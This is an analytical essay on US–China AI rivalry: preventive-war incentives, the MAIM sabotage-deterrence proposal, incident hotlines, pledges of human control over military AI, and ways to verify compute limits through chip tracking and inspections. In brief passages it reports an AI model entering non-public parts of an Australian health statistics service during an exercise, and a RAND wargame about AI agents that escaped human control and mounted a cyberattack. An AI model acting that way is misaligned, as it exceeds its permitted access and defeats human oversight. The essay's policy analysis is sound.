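Suppose the stake is now worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total, and each side still loses 10 if they fight. A and B are equally strong today, but A will soon have much better AI, and from next year B's chance of winning will be only 10%. If B fights now, it can expect (0.5 × 100) − 10 = 40. Both sides would prefer a lasting even split, which would give each of them 50, but A could break the agreement once it is stronger. Fighting next year would be worth only (0.1 × 90) − 10 = −1 to B, so B would then have to accept almost any terms. The most A can give B before then is this year's 10, so B does better to attack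 now.

With these numbers, a fall in B's chances from 50% to 44% would be enough to make B attack. Real states often decline by that much without starting a war, so something the model leaves out must restrain them. One possibility, which Fearon mentions, is that the rising state gives up some of the sources of its new strength.

Some analysts already discuss attacks of this kind. Jacob Stokes of CNAS has written that if China were about to reach AGI first, the US government should consider military strikes on the data centres involved. Data centres have also become targets in ordinary wars, as when Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

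Fearon himself thinks the fear behind such proposals is exaggerated. In his essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND, he argues that no AI is likely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker could not test a disarming strike in advance, and thousands of steps would have to go right. A government that feared for its missiles could smuggle warheads into the other country or hide submarines in a lake. If he is right, a state that lost the race to AGI would still be extremely dangerous to invade, so it would have much less reason to start a war to avoid losing.

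Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. He also points out that Beijing may not want to stop American research. It could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal the results, and try to use them better.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposes turning the threat of preventive attack into a system of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon, when the paper came out. They expect that any great power would act to stop a rival from gaining sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental work.

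*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They would start with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and fire missiles if nothing else worked. Knowing this, states would hold back. The paper recommends that governments agree on the order of these steps, discuss what would provoke them, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

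Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack that nobody could miss. MAIM requires a state to act before its rival finishes a research project, so the state has to know how far the project has progressed. The proposal's clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation builds the next.

### False alarms and missed breakthroughs

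Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that neither country could observe the other's AI progress well enough. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might count the chips correctly but miss a new algorithm that made most of them unnecessary. Research is spread over many laboratories and can advance suddenly. China would also have a strong incentive to spread false evidence that it was behind. Spying could add to the danger, since an agent sent to check on a rival's progress can also steal its technology.

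Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose there is a 5% chance this year that China is close to a decisive breakthrough. If it is, American intelligence raises the alarm 80% of the time, and if it isn't, there is still a 10% chance of a false alarm. The chance that an alarm is true is then:

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

Suppose that seven alarms in ten are false and the agencies still miss one breakthrough in five. They could accept weaker evidence and miss only one in twenty. But if that raised the chance of an alarm when there is no breakthrough to 25%, five alarms in six would be false. These numbers are invented, but the same difficulty arises in detecting any rare event. In 2024, Schmidt overestimated China's lag by well over a year, even though no enemy agency was trying to fool him in particular.

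Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, so MAIM has to be judged on whether it would improve visibility, and their answers to that question are mixed.

They say that frontier research needs data centres too large and hot to hide, and that most laboratories guard their secrets badly. A recursion would probably need a great many chips, so satellites could help show which countries were capable of one, but not whether one was happening. Even METR's invited team could not say precisely how much AI had sped up progress at Anthropic. A spy would have to identify the moment when AI-assisted research becomes fully automatic, and there may be no such moment. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* likewise objects that the proposal's red lines are unclear and that nobody could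 monitor them.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a state could cross a red line in AI research without its rival noticing, or stay behind it without its rival believing it.

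Some critics also fear that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years, which would give rivals time to investigate and intervene. This disagreement about speed may be the most important one, because a slow recursion makes both kinds of error easier to correct.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) also argues that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. The threat of sabotage therefore gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the state down by forcing it to spend money on protection, and that a state which hardened its laboratories and refused to talk would reveal its hostile intentions. But a peaceful state also has to protect its laboratories from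 thieves and saboteurs, so a frightened government would look much like an aggressive one, which is the security dilemma again.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare AI sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Perry World House (2026) noted that American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities had not yet succeeded. The facilities were large, fixed and well studied, and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, whereas China has hundreds.

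### When uncertainty makes leaders cautious

A government that can't tell what its rival has may also be unsure that its own attack would work. In a 2025 essay, Fearon gives the example of cyber warfare. If either side's systems might contain hidden enemy code, commanders will have less trust in any complicated operation, and he thinks this could be "a mild force for peace". An invasion of Taiwan would be among the most complicated operations a military could attempt. But Fearon adds that if one side could remove its rival's code from its own systems while disabling the rival's communications, it would have much less reason to hesitate.

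*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that if the uncertainty disappeared, a state that was sure it was losing might take extreme steps, such as detonating a nuclear weapon high above the coast to burn out data centres hundreds of kilometres inland. By contrast, Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, and that moving through it faster could be safer. Her argument assumes that rivals could watch each other's progress reasonably well, which is in doubt.

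These views can be reconciled by asking what leaders are uncertain about. A government that simply weighs gains against losses will attack if

P × S × L > C

Here P is the chance that the threat is real, S is the chance that an attack would remove it, L is the loss if nobody stops the threat, and C is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. The alarm in the earlier example had a 30% chance of being real. If L is 1,000, C is 200 and the attack is certain to work, the left side is 300, so the government would attack even though the alarm is probably false. If the attack has only a 50% chance of working, the left side is 150 and the government would wait.

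When leaders fear an enormous loss, doubt about the rival's progress is dangerous because even a small chance of that loss can justify an attack. Leaders are more cautious when they doubt their own weapons, as long as they admit that doubt to themselves. A government that expects better evidence next month can wait for it, unless it thinks the chance to act will have gone by then. With ordinary military AI, it can usually wait, since armed forces take years to absorb new technology. Leaders will probably be least cautious in a race to superintelligence that they believe will end suddenly.

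Caution also depends on how much the attacker stands to lose. If C were 20 instead of 200, as it might be for an untraceable cyberattack, the same government would attack even with only a 10% chance of success. Uncertainty is therefore much more likely to prevent missile strikes than covert sabotage.

Quiet sabotage could still start a larger crisis if the victim blamed the wrong country. So could an accident mistaken for an attack. RAND ran an exercise in which players acting as the president's senior security advisers had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped human control. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that a key need was to work out who or what was responsible. A channel for the two countries to report incidents to each other might help, if they believed each other's reports.

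Governments can also reduce the loss they fear from a rival's AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States put less effort into winning or slowing the race and more into being able to withstand whatever a rival builds. That would lower L in the formula. If the feared loss fell from 1,000 to 500, an estimated 30% chance of it would no longer justify an attack costing 200, even one that was certain to work.

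## What the two governments have agreed to tell each other

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. By the end of 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue, to warn each other of serious accidents and, according to the American side, to keep people involved in military decisions. Neither had agreed to tell the other what its models, drones or targeting systems can do. To judge each step, it helps to ask what one government would learn about the other and whether it could tell if the other broke its word.

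### Geneva, Lima and A Coruña

The talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024 produced no joint statement. Chris McGuire, who led policy on China and AI at President Biden's National Security Council, recalls in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington sent technical experts to set out shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about American controls on chip exports. McGuire wants Washington to tighten those controls. Beijing said its delegation also included officials from its science and industry ministries. If McGuire's account is broadly right, the Americans learned more about what China wanted than about its AI capabilities.

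Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", a line that Lonergan (2026) quotes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. The pledge covers only the final decision, so either country can still use AI to detect incoming missiles or draft the options a leader chooses from. McGuire calls the pledge sensible but thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", because he sees no other military capability where both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

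Eighteen months after Lima, officials had not worked out what the pledge meant in practice. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler write in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) that China raised AI when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. The two leaders did not discuss it in depth, and no further talks followed.

Neither the United States nor China signed a wider declaration on responsible military AI in February 2026, Reuters reported, though 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, did. Its 20 principles were not very demanding and included human responsibility for AI weapons, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. Both countries had endorsed a vaguer statement at the first of these summits, in The Hague in 2023, and the United States had endorsed another in Seoul in 2024 without China.

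### One summit, two texts

Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue in which each country would tell the other about AI incidents that affected national security. Lonergan quotes Bessent as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency".

The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*. Instead, each government published its own account. The wording below comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

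| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "for SI incidents" | "for AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Beijing evidently did not feel bound by this. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the leaders' next meeting, reports Xi speaking of "artificial intelligence" and, a paragraph later, Trump speaking of "super intelligence".

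The difference is probably harmless as long as both governments mean the same thing. But most researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so in a dispute, an official who didn't want to report a malfunctioning drone could argue that no super intelligence was involved. A shared definition of an incident would rule out that argument, but neither government has published one.

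Both deadlines allowed for a meeting in November, but it is unclear whether one took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had announced no separate date. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, and Xi raised the safety risks of AI. But neither the official Chinese account nor a Reuters report of what Bessent said when he got home mentions a session of the dialogue. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, their officials may have met in private, or the meeting may have been delayed.

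### The channel for incidents

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel would let either government swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. Public statements do not specify what counts as a serious incident, who would operate the channel, what "swiftly" means, or what steps would follow an alert. Berkowitz had pointed out in September that nobody knew which incidents would qualify, and after two months of preparation that question had still not been answered publicly.

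The channel could still help the two governments tell whether an event was an accident or an attack. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to American computers and suspected the NSA. A prompt call from Washington would have offered them an innocent explanation.

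That call would happen only if OpenAI noticed the intrusion and told the government, and officials then decided to admit it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that Washington work closely with AI developers in its talks with China, while staying alert to their commercial interests. The channel is a good reason to work closely with them, since a developer will often be the first to know that something has gone wrong.

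Beijing would also have to believe the call, even though an American government whose spies had just lost their cover could say the same thing. Suppose that eight in ten such intrusions are accidents, that governments report three quarters of their accidents, and that they pass off half of their deliberate attacks as accidents. The chance that a reported accident is genuine is then:

(0.8 × 0.75) ÷ (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.86

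The call would raise Beijing's estimate from 80% to only 86%. If each alert had to include technical records that are hard to fake, so that governments could pass off only one deliberate attack in twenty as an accident, the estimate would rise to 98%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that an alert's contents matter as well as its speed. But such records would also show Beijing how the model had broken in, which gives Washington a reason to send a vague message or none.

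Beijing also could not easily detect a failure to report. It would have to discover the incident on its own and then show that Washington had known about it. A year without alerts might mean that there were no accidents, that accidents happened but nobody noticed, or that somebody noticed but did not report them.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on a role for humans in military decisions. He described the agreement in three ways that would allow very different things (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

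| Bessent's words | What a military could still do |
|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Use software that recommends targets, but not a drone that chooses one alone |
| "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Let drones choose their own targets in minor actions |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Let drones choose every target once a general has ordered the operation |

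Neither military is likely to want software that can start a war without orders. The loosest version would therefore forbid almost nothing either is planning, but the strictest would rule out many of the drones both are trying to build.

In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" but does not mention military decisions. China had used similar language in September, so this account contains no new commitment. Xi may have agreed to more in private, and Bessent had an interest in presenting the trip as a success. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

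### Why a promise of human control is so hard to check

When software aims a missile, a foreign observer with satellites and radar cannot tell whether an officer approved the launch or the software fired on its own. The difference lies in a few seconds of activity inside a command post, or in one setting in a program.

Even an observer inside the command post might struggle to judge how much control the officers have. Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets a day and that 20 officers each spend ten hours checking them. Each target gets 12 minutes of an officer's time. If the software improves and proposes 10,000, each gets 72 seconds. A human approves every strike in both cases, but in the second the officers may barely be reviewing the targets.

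Drones make the question even harder. An operator might choose an area and release a drone, which then finds its own target after jamming cuts the link. The operator was involved but did not choose the target. Engineers who captured the drone might learn that it could attack without an operator, but not whether its commander had allowed it to.

The nuclear pledge has the same weakness. In September 1983 Soviet satellites signaled that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, and the public did not learn of it until the 1990s. If the Soviet Union had replaced Petrov with software, Washington would probably not have noticed until the software made a mistake.

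Governments have their own reasons to keep such promises. Leaders dislike losing control of their weapons, and Chinese officers seem especially keen to keep decisions at the top. But governments are more tempted to hand over control when communications fail or time runs short, which is when a rival would most want to rely on the promise.

| Step | What each side could learn about the other | Could it detect a breach? |
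|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | What it wants and worries about | There was no promise to break |
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | One limit it says it accepts | Almost never |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | How it tests models and thinks about risk | It would notice a missed meeting, but not a false statement |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Whether a particular event was an accident | Only if it discovered the incident itself |
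| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Very little until somebody defines it | Almost never |

A planner could not learn from any step in the table how well the other side's drones fight. That may not be bad, since in some formal models rivals take more risks when they learn that they are nearly equal. Information about intentions looks more useful, but a government can easily fake it if it only has to make a statement.

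### Lessons from the Cold War

Lonergan, writing two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They would not hold back either country's AI or change the balance between the two, and they include no means of enforcement or verification. A rule that humans must take part in military decisions has the form of arms control, because it would limit how armies use AI, but it also has no means of enforcement.

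Confidence-building measures have helped before. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, Washington needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The following June, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct line. The line used teleprinters because diplomats feared that leaders speaking by telephone might misunderstand each other, and operators sent test messages every hour to check that it worked.

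Its first real use came during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off towards it. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to help the ship. Soviet officers could already see that aircraft were moving, and they learned why from the message. An AI incident channel would have the same purpose.

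The hotline did not stop either side from building missiles, and leaders could lie over it. When President Carter used it in December 1979 to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government, whose leader Soviet forces had just killed, had asked for the troops.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 addressed dangerous encounters between American and Soviet warships, which had been shadowing each other so closely that they sometimes collided. In 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* scraped against Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

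Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or cover submerged submarines.

A major advantage of the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement was that the victim of a breach nearly always saw it. If a Soviet destroyer aimed its guns at an American ship, the American captain could photograph it, and an admiral could present the photograph at the next annual meeting. If China let software choose its targets, the Americans would see nothing they could photograph as evidence.

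Rules can be broken even when breaches are easy to see, though. The United States and China agreed on rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and extended them to aircraft a year later. The Pentagon still counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft between late 2021 and late 2023, and released photographs and videos of some. Beijing replied that the Americans should stop flying so close to China.

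### Calls that nobody answered

A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who would not take his calls. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that on the few occasions when Washington had used its hotline to China, it had "rung in an empty room". In February 2023 Beijing refused the Pentagon's request for a call between defence ministers, made just after an American jet had shot down a Chinese balloon.

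One reason may be that Chinese officials cannot speak until the leadership has settled its position, which takes time in a centralised system. Another is that Beijing has long suspected that crisis hotlines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China, and it would rather discourage those operations. Better communications equipment will not help, because neither reason has much to do with technology.

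McGuire adds that China has never been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which taught American and Soviet leaders how close they could come to disaster. He sees Beijing's interest in AI talks mostly as an attempt to get American technology. This may be too pessimistic where accidents are concerned, since they threaten China too. But the record suggests that a channel set up when relations are calm may not work in a crisis.

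After the September summit, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two militaries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. To make the AI channel work better than earlier ones, the two governments could name the office that answers it, test the channel every day as Washington and Moscow tested theirs, and set a deadline for acknowledging an alert. An official could confirm that a message had arrived without needing permission to discuss it. A missed test would be easy to detect, unlike most breaches of the promises made so far.

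### Notices, definitions and markings

Other proposals would go further without requiring inspection. In *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 CNAS paper, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 agreement on naval incidents. It would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near each other. Stokes and Remler raise two questions that such rules would have to answer: what happens when one country's drone ship collides with another's, and what happens when an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target.

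The drone ship is the easier case because both sides can see where it goes, and each could complain about a breach without knowing anything about the software. This is probably the most promising of the proposals, at least for ships and aircraft. It would help much less with cyberattacks, where even the attacker's identity may be in doubt.

Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking autonomous systems. Under the international collision rules, a vessel that cannot steer normally already hoists two black balls by day so that others keep away. If an uncrewed ship carried a comparable mark, a captain would know not to read its failure to answer the radio as a threat. But a navy would certainly remove the mark in a war, and could leave it off at any other time. Outsiders would then struggle to prove that the ship had been steering itself.

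The United States and the Soviet Union set a good precedent for advance notice of tests in 1988, when they agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range missile, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. Notice of a large drone-swarm exercise could serve the same purpose, and other countries could use ships and satellites to check that the exercise took place as announced. Notice of a test run on a computer would be much less useful, because outsiders could not watch it.

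Shared evaluation methods would address Jack Shanahan's worry that both countries will field untested systems. Bessent expects the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, has said that cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. If American officials knew how the PLA tests its targeting software, they could judge how careful the PLA was without learning the test results. However, the PLA could share rigorous procedures that it does not follow.

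Many of the other ideas depend on agreed definitions. The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further help from an operator. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, China proposed a much narrower definition of the weapons a treaty should cover. They would have to be lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate, and able to develop beyond human expectations. A drone that picks out and attacks tanks by itself, but can be recalled by its operator, meets the American definition and not the Chinese one. China could therefore fly thousands of these drones without breaking a promise never to use "autonomous weapons" as it defines them.

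Experts from both countries have discussed such problems in unofficial talks for several years. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* lists terminology and confidence-building measures among the topics of these talks. The experts can speak more freely than diplomats, but they cannot commit their governments.

Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* comes out of this kind of work and has an American and a Chinese author. Melanie Sisson, the American, separates measures that make an AI-caused military crisis less likely from measures that limit its damage. She acknowledges that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely any type of crisis is, which makes it hard to decide what to regulate first. Xiao replies in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that any confidence-building measure between the two countries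 requires them to move beyond the security dilemma.

Xiao's condition may be too demanding. The United States and the Soviet Union were still deep in a security dilemma in 1972, yet their navies agreed on rules because neither wanted a collision. Without reliable odds for each type of crisis, negotiators could start with behaviour both sides can see. They could also plan to limit the damage, for instance by agreeing in advance how to shut down a runaway cyberattack, since each government would have its own reasons to carry out the plan once the attack had begun.

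## How an agreement on AI could be verified

A treaty on AI could limit how much computing goes into a training run, what models can do, or what armed forces may use AI for. Each limit would need different evidence. A large training run takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can count and measure. To check a model's abilities, inspectors would have to test the model and then confirm that its owner is using the same one. An army might leave no trace if it broke a rule requiring an officer to approve every strike.

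Most research on verification is about training runs, because they are the easiest to measure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors must confirm that declared AI work is what its owner claims, and that nobody is doing undeclared large-scale work, meaning work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months.

### A draft treaty with exact limits

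Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce the treaty. The researchers did not write it to control military AI, and they acknowledge that neither government is ready to sign. But its limits are exact, so it is possible to test whether they would work.

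| Operations in a training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports the run in advance and uses only approved methods; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model older than the treaty | Banned |

The ban would have covered some models that already existed. DeepSeek's V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

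The draft also limits hardware. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared building open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to submit a register of these chips and would have to update it every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed.

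The figure of 16 chips is based on how long cheating would take. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would reach 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. A small unregistered owner could therefore easily cross the reporting threshold but would struggle to carry out a banned run.

To enforce limits like these, inspectors would have to go through four steps.

| Step | Who does it | What it reveals | Could it start now? |
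|---|---|---|---|
| Declare and count advanced chips | Governments and chip makers, with inspectors checking | How many chips a country has, and who owns them | Yes, by visiting |
| Locate the data centres | Intelligence agencies from outside, inspectors on the ground | Where the computing power is | Yes, for large sites |
| Confirm what they run | Inspectors and engineers whom both countries accept | Whether the chips did the declared work | Only crudely |
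| Look for undeclared sites | Intelligence agencies, electricity companies, whistleblowers | Whether the register is complete | Yes for large sites, doubtful for small ones |

### Declaring and counting chips

The simplest way to check a register of chips is to visit the buildings, compare the chips with the register, and install cameras so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think governments could start this immediately. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because developers can spread a training run over many buildings, while very few factories make the chips.

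The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, one Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and three firms make nearly all the fast memory they need. Inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory and track them to a declared building. Inspectors would also need access to China's own chip factories, which are growing.

Chips already sold are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch traced to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest but would still be missing about a million, enough to fill a hundred data centres of 10,000 chips each.

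A server could also help to verify a chip's location by sending the chip a coded message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip with a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, since networks are often slow. The method also depends on a key inside the chip staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could reply from somewhere else.

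American export controls are already producing a version of this. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on 1 December that Nvidia will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of its chips for Commerce Department audits. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make location checks compulsory. In March the chip industry's trade association called such rules "potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

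Washington would learn about American chips abroad from these checks, but Beijing would learn nothing about chips in the United States, and neither government would learn about chips made in China. Even so, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) makes a reasonable case that export enforcement is a good place to test methods that a treaty might need later.

### Finding and inspecting data centres

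Cooling equipment reveals a large data centre. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. They note that their 10,000-chip threshold is based on this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

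Once inspectors know where a site is, they can visit it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as "currently deployable" but notes that it requires many people and cannot be continuous. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors over 700 nuclear facilities, uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to keep watch between visits.

Checking what leaves a site would be less useful for AI than it was for missiles. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray lorries leaving each other's former missile factories, but could not enter the factories. They were looking for something the size of a missile. A finished AI model can leave a data centre on a portable drive or through a cable, so inspectors would need to know what happens inside.

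### Confirming what the chips are doing

Inspectors can audit a data centre's computing time. The owner lists every job, and the inspectors check that the jobs took place and calculate how much time is left over. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 30 days it could perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A banned run of 10²⁴ operations would take 4% of that, so to rule it out the inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the site's capacity.

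Inspectors can check a training job without seeing the model or its data. Suppose an American company says that its chips spent March training a particular model. During training, the company saves a copy of the model every hour and calculates a fingerprint of each copy, a short string of characters that changes completely if anything in the file changes. It gives the inspectors only the fingerprints, from which nobody can reconstruct the files.

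At the end of the month, the inspectors pick some hours at random. The company loads the saved copies and training data for those hours into a small, isolated computer cluster that both governments have examined. The cluster repeats each hour's training and compares the result with the fingerprint from March. The inspectors learn only whether the two match. If 4% of the declared hours were false, a random check of 75 hours would have a more than 95% chance of catching at least one.

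Two runs of the same job can differ slightly because of rounding, so engineers have to control for that or allow small differences. Scher and Thiergart call a cluster that both sides trust "a tall order". Repeating a job also shows only that the declared work is genuine, not that the chips did nothing else in the meantime.

Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of evidence. The readiness column below combines their judgements with those of Scher and Thiergart and those in the MIRI draft.

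| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of its own work | Two to five years for a version that could resist a state |
| Network taps | Devices copy the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared jobs | Under two years to design and test one related device |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power or other signals and compare them with the declared jobs | Laboratory tests |
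| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Could start now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start now |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | In use already |

In their view, any one layer could verify a treaty by itself if states built it fully, and several together would cover each other's failures. If the six layers were independent and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, one violation in 64 would escape them all. Real layers would be less independent, because the same government could deceive the inspectors, brief the staff before interviews and tamper with the meters.

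The time estimates leave out the years needed to install new equipment in data centres. Scher and colleagues expect retrofitting existing chips to take another one or two years, if inspectors already know where the chips are. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site. If they could not tell what some chips were doing, the draft would require the owner to switch them off. At 2025 prices, 10,000 idle H100s would be worth more than $300 million.

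A cheaper option is for inspectors to divide a data centre into groups of chips joined only by slow cables, to make prohibited training impractical. In ordinary training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas answering users mostly involves sending text. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one full update is two terabytes, which would take almost 11 minutes over a link of 25 gigabits a second. The same link could easily carry text for 100,000 users at once. Scher and Thiergart think this approach would need only minor changes to existing technology, but it is less effective against newer training methods, which exchange updates much less often.

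### Tests on real chips

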